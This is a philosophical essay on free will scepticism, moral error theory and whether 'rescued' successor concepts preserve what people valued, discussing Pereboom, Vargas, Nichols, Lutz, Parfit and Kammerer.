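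*Libertarians* about free will think some choices are free because earlier events don't settle them. Pereboom and Caruso object that if earlier events leave it open which choice occurs, nothing about the agent settles it either, so she has no more control than if earlier events had settled it. Some libertarians answer that the agent herself, rather than any event in her, causes the choice. Pereboom and Caruso admit this would give her enough control, but they don't think it fits our best theories in physics.

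Pereboom and Caruso would nevertheless keep a good deal of responsibility. We can still ask a wrongdoer why he did it, whether he thought it was right, and what it shows about his intentions, and we can ask him to apologise. These forward-looking practices aim to protect people, reconcile them and improve the wrongdoer's character, and none of them requires that he deserve to suffer. We can also still judge acts good or bad, since a killer's acts are bad even if a brain disease caused them. Obligation is less secure. If people are obliged to do only what they can do, and Plum couldn't have acted differently, then perhaps he had no obligation to spare White. Pereboom and Caruso don't think they have to concede this, but say we could have morality without obligation.

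Retributive punishment doesn't survive, since all the sceptics agree that it lacks the justification it needs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*. Pereboom and Caruso would replace it with something like quarantine. We may confine a woman who carries a dangerous infection, although she has done nothing to deserve it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. We may confine dangerous criminals on the same ground. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, which comments on Pereboom's 2014 book, explains that Pereboom regards this as a justification for incapacitating criminals, not for punishing them.

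The philosopher Saul Smilansky has objected that people in quarantine have a claim to comfortable lives, so prisons run like quarantine would have to be so pleasant that they would deter nobody. Defenders can answer that losing one's freedom is unpleasant even in a comfortable prison. But they must accept that any hardship beyond what protection requires is unjustified, which would rule out much of what now happens in prisons.

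### Vargas's revised responsibility

Manuel Vargas agrees with the sceptics that ordinary thinking about responsibility includes belief in a kind of freedom we have no good reason to think we have. But in *Building Better Beings* (2013) he recommends changing the concept instead of discarding it. On his account, a person is responsible for an action if, in the circumstances, she could recognise the relevant moral considerations and act on them. He justifies praising and blaming such people on the grounds that it makes them better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them.

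Vargas can say that we blame a man for what he did, while the practice of blaming is justified by its effects over time. So his view doesn't imply that we should blame someone whenever it would do him good. Similarly, a referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, even if that penalty spoils the game, but the rule exists because football is better with it.

Vargas's concept still distinguishes people who understand what they are doing from people who don't. It keeps blame for past acts and even a kind of desert, because someone who breaks the rules deserves what the rules prescribe. It drops independence from earlier causes. It also drops basic desert, because wrongdoers deserve blame only under a practice that has good effects. So retributive punishment can survive only as part of a practice justified by its good effects. If long sentences leave prisoners less able to respond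 to moral considerations, that counts against the sentences by Vargas's own standard.

Pereboom could accept much of this, since he also defends forward-looking blame. The two disagree mainly about whether to describe the result as moral responsibility and desert. The choice of words has effects. A judge, for example, may find it easier to impose a ten-year sentence if she can tell the man he deserves it than if she has to say that a useful practice prescribes it.

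### Nichols's two permissible verdicts

In *Bound* (2015), Shaun Nichols argues that most people believe, on poor grounds, that their choices aren't determined. He thinks the way we use the term "free will" then allows us to say either that there is no free will or that it isn't what we thought. He leans towards keeping free will for practical reasons.

Angry blame helps people cooperate. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002, players could contribute money to a common project. Contributions rose when players could pay to fine those who gave too little, and fell when they couldn't. Pereboom and Caruso mention a critic, Nichols, who fears that people without a belief in basic desert would have too few ways to deal with wrongdoing. They reply that forward-looking responsibility gives people enough ways to do so.

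If we follow Nichols and keep free will, we keep the word, the everyday examples and nearly all our practices of praise and blame, and drop only the belief that nothing earlier determined the choice. We can keep retribution too. Nichols has defended what he calls "brute retributivism", the view that most people accept that wrongdoers should be punished without deriving this rule from any theory. If the rule never depended on a theory of free choice, we can reject such a theory without giving up the rule.

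This describes the citizen very well if she still wants wrongdoers to suffer after dropping her theory. But she then has no further reason for the rule that they should suffer, and she may want one before she helps to lock a man up. The experiment on cooperation gives her a reason to approve of fines that change people's behaviour, but not a reason for retribution, which is the wish that wrongdoers suffer even when it changes nothing.

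### What should an error theorist do now?

Free choice has candidate successors that fit some of the old concept, but a moral error theorist thinks that nothing in the world comes close enough to rightness for any moral judgement to be true. He then has to decide what to do about moral judgement, which is a large part of his life. In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) tells a story about Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. Errol finds his friend Rachel watching a news report about a serial killer. She says, "God, this is awful!" and asks whether he agrees.

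Lutz notes that an error theorist can ask what he should do without contradicting himself. The "should" concerns what would serve the theorist's own goals, such as having true beliefs and keeping his friends. Lutz doesn't think the arguments against morality affect such advice.

Errol could stop making moral judgements, as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston. Richard Garner and Ian Hinckfuss recommend this *abolitionism*, and they don't regard it as a sacrifice. In their view, moralising inflames disputes, makes compromise harder, protects elites and encourages war (Kalf 2023, *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*). These are large empirical claims, and people also fight over land and water without much moralising. The main drawback of abolition is that Errol would have trouble talking to Rachel and would lose a source of self-restraint that might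 have stopped him from doing things he would regret. Lutz also doubts that people can drop patterns of thought they have had since early childhood.

Joyce thinks Errol should treat morality as a useful fiction. *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* (Jaquet 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. Errol could believe only that killing is wrong *according to the moral story*, as people believe that a detective solves the case in a television series. Or he could make-believe that killing is wrong, accepting it in everyday life and rejecting it when he thinks most critically. Joyce recommends make-believe because he expects it to help people resist temptation.

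Lutz objects that a fiction can't do this unless people are deceived by it. A Sherlock Holmes enthusiast may enjoy visiting Baker Street, but if she runs there to warn Holmes about Moriarty, she has mistaken fiction for reality. Similarly, if Errol refrains from stealing only because of a story, he seems to be treating the story as true. But a thought can motivate someone who doesn't believe it. Joyce describes someone who gets through his exercises by telling himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups, even though he knows that forty-nine would be nearly as good. It is harder to believe that such a thought would hold up against a strong temptation to steal. Another drawback of fictionalism, as Lutz says, is that it treats some of Errol's deepest convictions as a game.

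Jonas Olson advises Errol to keep his moral beliefs. In the seminar room he should attend to the error theory, and in everyday life he should believe that killing is wrong. Olson thinks people already do something like this when they believe a brilliant speaker while she talks, even though they know she is a liar. Lutz replies that these listeners have changed their minds and will change them back later. Either way, the main problem with *conservationism* is inconsistency. Errol would have to plan to believe things he has concluded are false, and his plan might fail whenever he remembered why he made it.

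The remaining option is *substitutionism*, which Lutz defends. On this view, Errol should replace the belief that killing is wrong with a true belief that can serve a similar purpose, such as the belief that he strongly disapproves of killing. To find a good substitute, he starts with the old concept's commitments, drops the one that nothing satisfies, and keeps the rest. Lutz calls the result the *salvaged concept*. Errol can then tell Rachel that the killer is awful and mean that he disapproves of the killer as strongly as she does.

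The drawback is that Rachel will misunderstand Errol, and he knows it. Lutz compares him with a man called Steve on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Steve's partner, Rhonda, can't grasp the difference between a rhombus and a square, so he points at a rhombus and says, "There's a square." This gives Rhonda the only information that matters to either of them. Errol's substitute works in the same way as long as Rachel only wants to know whether he shares her horror. If she asks him whether the killer had a reason to stop even if he didn't want to, Errol has to drop the substitute and tell her that he is an error theorist.

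Jaquet argues that this is only a version of abolitionism. If belief in objective moral facts is non-negotiable for moral judgement, then Errol's new beliefs aren't moral judgements, and an abolitionist can have them too. The abolitionist could invent the word "rong" for acts that cause great distress, and someone who used "wrong" with the same meaning would differ only in spelling. Kalf replies that abolitionists wouldn't accept these substitutes. They object to moralising because of what it does to people, and when Errol says that the killer did wrong, Rachel hears an ordinary moral judgement. If moral words inflame disputes, they will do so whatever Errol privately means by them.

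Kalf's reply seems right about substitutes that keep the old words but less convincing about those that don't. Nobody would mistake "this causes great distress" for a moral judgement just because of its wording. An abolitionist could happily say it, as Garner does when he recommends replacing morality with other ways of motivating people.

### How substitution differs from rescue

Substitution can look just like rescue, because rescuers and substitutionists both find the part of the old concept that survives, attach their feelings to it and often keep the old word. But a rescuer says that the old concept was about the successor all along, whereas a substitutionist admits that the old concept failed and adopts a new one for a purpose.

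A woman makes a great sacrifice to keep a promise because she thinks she has to, regardless of what she wants. If we can rescue "ought", she is right that she ought to keep it and wrong only about what makes that true. If we can only replace "ought" with another concept, her belief is false and she makes the sacrifice for a reason that doesn't exist. She may still decide to care about promises from then on because of what they do for people who depend on one another.

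For Lutz, whether a change rescues a concept or substitutes another depends on whether the commitment that failed was negotiable. If it was, people can drop it and still be talking about morality, and philosophers call the result a *reforming definition*. If it wasn't, dropping it changes the subject, though perhaps to something close enough for most purposes. In his 2018 paper on Mackie, Kalf discusses Mark Johnston, who thinks people's picture of values as objective doesn't guide them when they decide what to call good. For Johnston, a concept without that picture keeps what was central in the old one, and moral judgements made with it can be true. Kalf thinks Mackie proposed a very similar change as a replacement for a concept that had failed.

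Errol might misjudge whether the failed commitment was negotiable. Lutz points out that if it was negotiable after all, a substitutionist will be guided by genuine moral reasons without realising it. So it may matter little for everyday conduct which description is correct.

The difference between a successor like temperature and a substitute matters more when people want to change the successor. We can't redesign temperature to suit ourselves, but we can change a substitute as long as it still serves its purpose. According to Kalf, Mackie thought we might have to remake parts of morality as circumstances change.

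The difference between a successor and a substitute also matters when people want to rely on the old concept's authority. Vargas's concept of responsibility is close to a substitute in this respect, because he justifies it by what it achieves. A citizen who adopts it has to defend each punishment by the effects of the practice of punishment. She can't also say that an offender deserves his sentence in the sense she used to believe in, because she gave up that sense when she accepted that nobody has the freedom it requires.

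### How near is near enough?

Rescuers and substitutionists both need to know how good a successor has to be. Arbital mentions a generous standard, which Leif K-Brooks intended for free will in particular. Under this standard, good reductionists have the job of explaining how things exist "if they have any scrap of reality". The standard works for heat, but demons also meet it, since something did cause the convulsions that people blamed on them.

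By Lutz's practical standard, a substitute is good enough if it lets someone with normal goals live well. *The Goal Problem in the 'Now What' Problem* objects that all such proposals give people a reason to accept them only if those people have certain goals. If we describe the goals in enough detail for the proposal to follow from them, most people probably don't have them. A philosopher can instead claim only that people who have these goals should accept the substitute, but that is a much weaker claim. For example, Errol's substitute suits someone who mainly wants to agree with his friends and avoid false beliefs, but it won't satisfy someone who looked to morality to learn when her own attitudes were wrong.

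It is possible, though, to say how confident a person should be before she acts on a successor, even if she isn't sure what mattered in the old concept. Suppose the citizen thinks there is a probability p that a choice with earlier causes can make a man deserve to suffer. Let B be how bad it would be to spare a man who deserves it, and C how bad it would be to make a man suffer who doesn't. If retribution is the only reason for punishing him, she should punish only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

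p > C / (B + C)

The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If she agrees, C is at least ten times B, and she needs to be at least 91 per cent confident. Anyone who finds Pereboom's stories about Plum even moderately persuasive will be less confident than that. The warmth-lover doesn't risk hurting anyone, so C is close to zero and almost any successor is acceptable.

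To fill in B and C, the citizen has to be surer of her concern for people who might suffer needlessly than of retribution. Someone who doubted all her values at once would have no basis for filling them in. Errol can still appeal to his desires, but Bart Streumer, an error theorist who denies that there are reasons of any kind, can't do even that. Jaquet remarks that the question of what to do now does not arise for Streumer.

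## What a rescue preserves and what it can lose

Even if the citizen is confident enough in some successor to free choice to act on it, she still doesn't know how much of what she valued the successor preserves. That depends heavily on whether the successor is the very thing she valued or only resembles it.

### The same thing or nearly the same thing

If X is identical to Y, they can't differ in value, because only one thing is there to have a value. This follows from a principle that logicians call Leibniz's law:

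if X = Y, then whatever is true of X is true of Y

For example, if warmth is molecular motion and warmth keeps infants alive, then molecular motion keeps infants alive. The law applies to what things are worth but not to what people think they are worth, which is why Oedipus could want to marry Jocasta without wanting to marry his mother.

The law alone doesn't determine whether the warmth-lover should keep valuing warmth. Suppose he used to rate warmth at 10 and a crowd of rushing particles at 0. Once he learns that they are the same thing, he can't keep both ratings, but he could consistently either lower the first or raise the second. Under Yudkowsky's default rule, he should raise the second. He also has an independent reason to raise it. He knew warmth well from years of baths and summers but rated the particles without knowing what they did, so he should trust the rating he based on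 more knowledge.

The same reasoning can go the other way. A man admires an anonymous benefactor and despises his neighbour, whom he knows to be a swindler. When he learns that they are the same person, he should probably think less of the benefactor, because he knew far more about the neighbour.

If Y only approximates X, nothing follows about Y's value, since the value may have lain in the missing part. A bridge that stops five metres short of the far bank may contain 95 per cent of the steel of a complete bridge, but it is useless to anyone who wants to cross. A loaf with one slice missing has lost only the value of a slice. We can state the difference exactly. Let d measure how far Y differs from X. A small difference guarantees a small loss if there is some fixed number K such that

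|V(X) − V(Y)| ≤ K × d

For the loaf, K is roughly the price of bread per gram. No K works for the bridge, because even a tiny gap removes all its value as a crossing. So a close match reassures only someone who has reason to think her value is like the loaf's. A high score for one of Lewis's imperfect realizers doesn't give her that reason, because the score measures how well the realizer fits her beliefs, and she needs to know whether the value varies with that fit.

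Much of the heat example's appeal comes from the fact that heat *is* something in the water. Only because of that identity does the warmth-lover still have the heat he wanted. The Arbital article says that our inborn picture of moral responsibility and the other human cases may be "running skew to the real universe". If that is true of the citizen's idea of free choice, what happens when people choose is not quite free choice as she conceived it, because it is not independent of earlier causes. Her reason for punishing people may then be like the bridge.

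A rescuer could answer that the citizen had been thinking about real choices all along and merely had a false belief about them. On that view, she has exactly what she valued. But it may still be worth less than she thought, just as a treasured ring may be worth less to a woman who learns that her grandmother never wore it. So even if the rescuer is right, the citizen has to ask whether her false belief was her reason for valuing real choices.

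### Arguing from below

Many of the things people care about fall between identity and mere resemblance, because they consist of something without being identical to it. If we melt down a bronze statue, we destroy the statue but not the bronze, so the two can't be one and the same thing, although there was nothing in the statue besides bronze. Leibniz's law doesn't apply here, and the value of the bronze might differ from the value of the statue. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, gives this example and defends an argument about such cases that threatens rescue directly. Put generally, it runs:

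1. X just consists in Y.
2. If X just consists in Y, then X can matter only if Y matters in itself.
3. Y doesn't matter in itself.

It follows that X doesn't matter. Parfit uses the argument to conclude that being the same person tomorrow is not what gives us reason to care about tomorrow, but he also applies it to other subjects. Suppose that brain damage has made someone permanently unconscious while her heart still beats. She is alive, but her being alive consists only in her heart and other organs working. Parfit thinks we should ask whether it is good in itself that these organs keep working. If it isn't, he thinks we should conclude that it doesn't matter that she is still alive.

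Parfit also applies the argument to free will. Suppose we decide that free and unfree choices differ only in their kinds of cause, and that this difference, considered alone, is too slight to support any claim about guilt. Parfit says we should then conclude that it can't matter whether a choice was free. Either people can deserve punishment for unfree choices, or they can't deserve it for free ones. He doesn't assert that the difference is slight.

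The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and answers with an Argument from Above. As Parfit reports his view, facts that don't matter in themselves can matter because they make up something that does. If it is good to be alive, then it is good that the heart keeps beating, because that is what being alive consists in. Rescue follows the same direction as the Argument from Above. The warmth-lover values warmth and so comes to value the particles, while his despairing friend doesn't value particles and so stops valuing warmth.

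Johnston has a second objection. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles, and no fact about particles matters in itself. The Argument from Below would then imply that nothing matters, which Johnston takes to show that something is wrong with the argument.

Parfit replies by limiting his argument to cases in which the higher-level fact is *merely conceptual*, meaning that anyone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the relevant words could work it out. If I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and somebody tells me that they form a copse, I learn only that "copse" is a word for such a group, and nothing more about the hill. Similarly, if I know that I will be seasick on a Channel crossing, I may wonder whether seasickness counts as "pain", but the answer won't affect how I feel. If I cared about the answer, I would be treating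 language as more important than reality. Facts about particles are different, Parfit says, because someone who understood our language but knew only how the particles in a person's body moved couldn't work out everything relevant about that person.

This reply seems to rescue Parfit from nihilism, although some philosophers would deny that it does. They think an ideal reasoner who knew every particle's movements could work out that the ice was melting and the child was running for the door. If they are right, Parfit's limit excludes much less than he supposed. The warmth-lover can more safely question the third premise. No single molecule's motion matters to him, just as no single brick keeps out the rain, but together the motions thaw his hands and keep his house habitable, and that does seem to matter. When he despaired, he was considering the motions one at a time, or picturing them without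 anything they do together.

We can also test the Argument from Below on promises. A promise consists in somebody's saying certain words in certain circumstances, and the sounds don't matter in themselves. Yet promises seem to matter. Parfit could answer that the circumstances include another person who will plan her life around those words, and that her doing so matters. This seems right, and it shows that the argument's force depends on how much we include in Y, the facts that a promise consists in. The exercise is useful for the woman who sacrificed a great deal to keep her promise. She can set aside the word "ought" and list what the promise consists in. She will find that the list includes somebody relying on her but no binding force independent of everyone's attitudes.

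Johnston (1992), in *Reasons and reductionism*, defends our ordinary distinctions without claiming that they follow deep divisions in nature. A boundary may correspond only to our most serious practical concerns and still be as "deep" as anything gets, provided those concerns stand up to criticism. That condition brings him closer to Parfit than their arguments suggest, because asking what a boundary consists in, and whether one still cares about it once one knows, is a form of criticism. The warmth-lover's concern easily survives it, but the citizen's wish to punish may not, and she can't appeal to Johnston until she has examined it in the same way.

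### If experience is not what it seems

Yudkowsky's list of things to rescue includes happiness, which can seem pointless to someone who thinks of it as neurons firing. A philosopher who thinks happiness and pain are brain processes can treat them like heat. If pain is bad and is a certain pattern of brain activity, then that pattern is bad.

*Illusionists* about consciousness can't take this route so easily. A toothache seems to have a felt quality that the sufferer knows directly and couldn't describe to someone who had never felt pain. Philosophers call such qualities *phenomenal*. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish think that nothing has these qualities and that our brains misrepresent their own states as having them. They accept that people have toothaches, in the sense of states that hold their attention, keep them awake and send them to the dentist. But many people would say that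 a toothache is bad because of how it feels, and they seem to mean its phenomenal quality, which illusionists think doesn't exist.

Intuitively, some situations are good or bad because of the conscious experiences in them. François Kammerer argues in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) that illusionists have to take a position on this intuition. If they accept a link between phenomenal experience and value, they may have to revise many judgements about what is good or bad, since they hold that phenomenal experience does not exist. If they reject the link, they need to give reasons, because most people find it obvious.

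One way to reject the link between a value and a discredited concept is to attach the value to the concept's successor. Frankish calls the brain states that we mistake for phenomenal ones *quasi-phenomenal*. Someone with a toothache is in a state that she desperately wants to end and that keeps her from thinking about anything else. The illusionist can say that this is what was bad about toothache all along.

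Some patients with damage to the insula, a part of the brain, provide evidence for this reply. They report pain when a doctor pricks them but don't seem to mind it, and may even smile. If pain that the sufferer doesn't mind isn't bad, or isn't very bad, then an ordinary toothache may be bad mainly because the sufferer minds it. The evidence isn't decisive, because an opponent can say that minding is itself a matter of how something feels. Still, it gives the illusionist a reason to think that the part of suffering that matters survives, whereas the citizen has no such reason in the case of free choice.

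Kammerer later went further, arguing in a 2022 paper that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special importance for ethics. He defends this claim against the philosopher Leonard Dung in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024). Sentientism is roughly the view that a creature's capacity for experience gives it its moral standing. Kammerer's main argument is about our evidence for that view. People are sure that experience matters because they seem to observe its importance directly when they attend to their own pain or pleasure. But if materialism about the mind is true, such inner observation is seriously misleading about what experience is, so we have less reason to trust it about what experience is worth. He also argues that there may be no definite line between creatures that have experiences and those that don't, and that it would be strange for so much to depend on a vague boundary.

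Dung replies that materialists have to accept only moderate vagueness, which is compatible with experience having great moral importance. He also says that even if materialism gives us reason to distrust introspection about what experience is made of, it doesn't give us reason to distrust introspection about value.

Dung seems right about vagueness. Nobody can identify the moment a patient loses consciousness under an anaesthetic, but it matters enormously that the surgeon wait until well after it. His second reply is less secure. A witness who was wrong about the colour, size and shape of a car might still be right about its speed, but a jury would want another witness. Kammerer's argument therefore weakens one reason, perhaps the main one, for thinking that suffering matters. It doesn't show that suffering *doesn't* matter, and someone who thinks it matters because the sufferer wants it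 to stop can accept his premises without much alarm.

Kammerer suggests basing ethics on desire instead of experience, but this doesn't avoid his own objections either. The line between creatures that have desires and creatures that merely react is also vague. And people may be confident that their desires matter partly because of how hunger and fear feel. Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism* quotes him as saying that illusionism's consequences for value need not be gloomy. That is plausible if desire, or something like it, can ground most value, but he hasn't shown that it can do so without relying on the view he rejects.

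Parfit would not apply his own argument to suffering. He imagines that an insect wriggles after an injury, and that we know everything about its behaviour and nervous system. He finds it incredible that "Is it in great pain?" could then be merely a question about words, because he thinks that being in pain and being unconscious are two different possibilities for the insect. An illusionist may well have to disagree. If pain is nothing beyond what the nervous system does, then once we know all of that, the only remaining question is whether to call it "pain". By the Argument from Below, the insect's suffering then matters only if the activity in its nervous system matters in itself. Someone who thinks of an animal using everything it has to escape from an injury may well say that this activity does matter in itself. But she then values the activity, which is pain's successor, for its own features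 and not because it resembles pain. An illusionist can offer her only that resemblance, which isn't enough to infer that the successor has pain's value.

### Successors that agree until something new happens

A successor can seem entirely successful because nobody has yet met a case where it goes wrong. Suppose illusionists propose two successors to suffering. According to the first, a creature suffers if it is in a state that it misrepresents, when it attends to its own mind, as having a terrible felt quality. According to the second, a creature suffers if it is in a state that it strives to end. For adults with toothache, the two agree. But newborn babies and mice may be unable to attend to their own minds in the required way, and then only the second counts them as suffering. An illusionist who tested the first proposal only on her friends would find nothing wrong with it. (She could amend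 it to cover any state that a more reflective creature *would* misrepresent, but she would have to notice the babies first.)

In an example with less at stake, Parfit imagines a community where all children are born as twins, and where a child suffers psychological damage if its twin dies and leaves it an only child. People there think it very important that every child have a twin. Then some mothers start having triplets. Strictly speaking, these children have no twins, but it would be silly for their parents to despair, because what mattered was having at least one sibling. As long as every birth was a twin birth, "has a twin" and "has at least one sibling" applied to the same children, so nobody had to decide which was important.

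In symbols, let F be the set of familiar cases. Two successors, V₁ and V₂, can give the same value to everything in F and yet differ by

V₂(x) = V₁(x) + h(x)

where h is zero for every case in F and can be anything at all outside it. No number of judgements about familiar cases can tell us what h is. De Blanc's translation in the corridor has this weakness. It recovered the old states almost perfectly but couldn't reveal whether the programmer wanted the agent at the end of the corridor or three steps from the start.

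The danger is real for free choice. Parfit mentions a view on which a choice is "unfree" if we know how it was caused and "free" if we haven't yet discovered this. This view fits many of our present verdicts surprisingly well, though nobody would recommend it. We excuse a man whose violence doctors can explain by a brain tumour, and we blame an ordinary thief, whose greed nobody can trace through his brain. The other view in Parfit's example, that choices are free when they have the right kind of cause, gives the same two verdicts. But if neuroscientists one day learn to trace ordinary greed as well as they now trace the effects of tumours, the thief will still be free on this second view, while on the first we will have to excuse him and everyone else whose choices have been explained.

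People also create new cases. For most of history, nearly everything that tasted sweet was nourishing, and a parent who wanted her child to have sweet things didn't need to know whether she cared about the taste or the nourishment. A chemist discovered saccharin in 1879, and since then people have been able to get the taste without the nourishment. The more power people have to bring about what their successor concept ranks highly, the more likely they are to reach cases where the concept differs from what they cared about.

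A person can partly protect herself by considering in advance the cases where a successor and its closest rival differ, even imaginary ones, rather than just counting the familiar cases the successor fits. Parfit defends science fiction in philosophy on similar grounds. He thinks such cases can show us what we believe, though not what is true. They are still imperfect evidence about values, since people may react differently when the case is real.

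### Small losses

A value may go through several revisions, because the science that supplied its successor may itself be replaced. Suppose each revision keeps a fraction r of what remained after the one before. After n revisions, the fraction of the original left is

rⁿ

If a person revises a value five times and keeps 80 per cent of it each time, she ends up with 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the original, even though she could truthfully say at each stage that she had kept most of what she had. To keep at least half through five revisions, she would need to keep about 87 per cent each time. Even if she keeps 95 per cent each time, she will have less than half left after fourteen revisions.

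The calculation assumes that each revision removes a fixed proportion of whatever is left. If every revision affected only the same fifth of the concept, she would keep the other 80 per cent permanently, but five revisions that each removed a different fifth of the original would leave nothing. The calculation also assumes that a value comes in amounts, which suits the loaf better than the bridge. If the first revision removed the last five metres of the bridge, the bridge would already be useless, and the other four revisions could not reduce its value further.

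Probabilities compound in the same way. If a person is 80 per cent sure that each of five rescues kept what mattered, and the errors are independent, she should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five did.

Parfit's imaginary operations show which kinds of replacement can add up to a large change. In what he calls the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of a man's cells with exact duplicates. Even if they replace all of them, the person who wakes up is just like the original. In the Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not exactly similar, and the more the surgeons replace, the less the result resembles him. At the far end, the result is a copy of Greta Garbo. Parfit uses these cases to question whether there must always be an answer about who wakes up, but they also apply to a series of rescues, in which a value's object is replaced repeatedly. Replacing the object with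 an exact equivalent loses nothing however often one does it, because if heat is identical to one thing and that thing is identical to another, heat is identical to the last. Resemblance doesn't carry over in this way, so each object in a series can closely resemble the next while the first and last have almost nothing in common.

The citizen's concept of desert could change a great deal through such steps. She begins by thinking that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer because his soul was the ultimate source of his choice. When she stops believing in souls, she requires only that his choice had no earlier cause. Later she requires only that it expressed his character, then that he can recognise moral considerations, and finally that he belongs to a practice of blaming that has good effects, which is close to Vargas's account. Each step is small, but if somebody had offered her the final concept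 at the start, she would probably have said that it wasn't desert at all.

She may not have lost anything she should miss, because some of these steps may have corrected mistakes. To find out, she can compare the last concept with the first and ask for the reason behind each difference. She has changed her mind for a reason if she gave up the soul because she had good evidence against it and no longer thinks that punishment needs one, but she has drifted if she accepted each new concept only because it was close to the previous one. Measuring every candidate against the original also stops the losses from compounding. If each successor must keep 80 per cent of the *original*, she can never fall below that, although she may find that no candidate passes after a few discoveries.

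### What a rescuer can promise

After a rescue, someone who loves warmth can still apply his preferences to the world. If he knows the temperature of each arrangement of molecules, he can rank the arrangements exactly as he used to rank their temperatures. This is not evidence that the rescue was right, because the method guarantees the same ranking. He would also get it if he transferred his love of warmth to caloric, the fluid once believed to be heat, and assumed that hotter bodies contain more of it.

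If the successor is identical to what the warmth-lover valued, the rescuer can also promise that it has lost none of its worth, though not that it was ever worth as much as the warmth-lover believed. If the successor is only similar, the rescuer can't promise anything about its worth without knowing which features the value depended on.

He can say that some rescues will probably succeed. When a successor concept explains the experiences from which a value grew, it will probably keep satisfying the value in similar circumstances. Molecular motion warmed the bather in every bath he enjoyed, so he will very likely enjoy the next one. Success is more likely if the familiar cases were varied, since a rival successor would have had more chances to differ. It is less likely in circumstances unlike any in which the value grew. The citizen's case is much weaker than the bather's, because the successor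 to her concept may explain why she *felt* that the man deserved to suffer without making it at all probable that he deserved to.

Several kinds of evidence would show that a rescue had gone wrong. The clearest would be a new case where something ranks highly under the successor concept, but the person still finds it worthless after learning all the facts and having time to get used to them. A mother who discovers that her child has been living on saccharin can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of value. Another warning sign is that the successor appeals to the person only under its old name, since she then seems to be relying on the word, much as Parfit warns. Her past can also count against the rescue if she finds that she consistently stopped caring whenever the feature the successor lacks was absent. Scientists may also withdraw the identity on which the rescue depended,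 and she then has to ask again whether she has the same thing or only a similar one.

Nearly all this evidence comes from a person's old feelings, so it is available only while the person still has them. In discussing the rescue of "should", Arbital recommends that people keep noticing whether their new theory seems right by their earlier, less orderly intuitions, and perhaps be prepared to back out if it has serious problems. They can do this only because they can't edit their feelings to match the successor.
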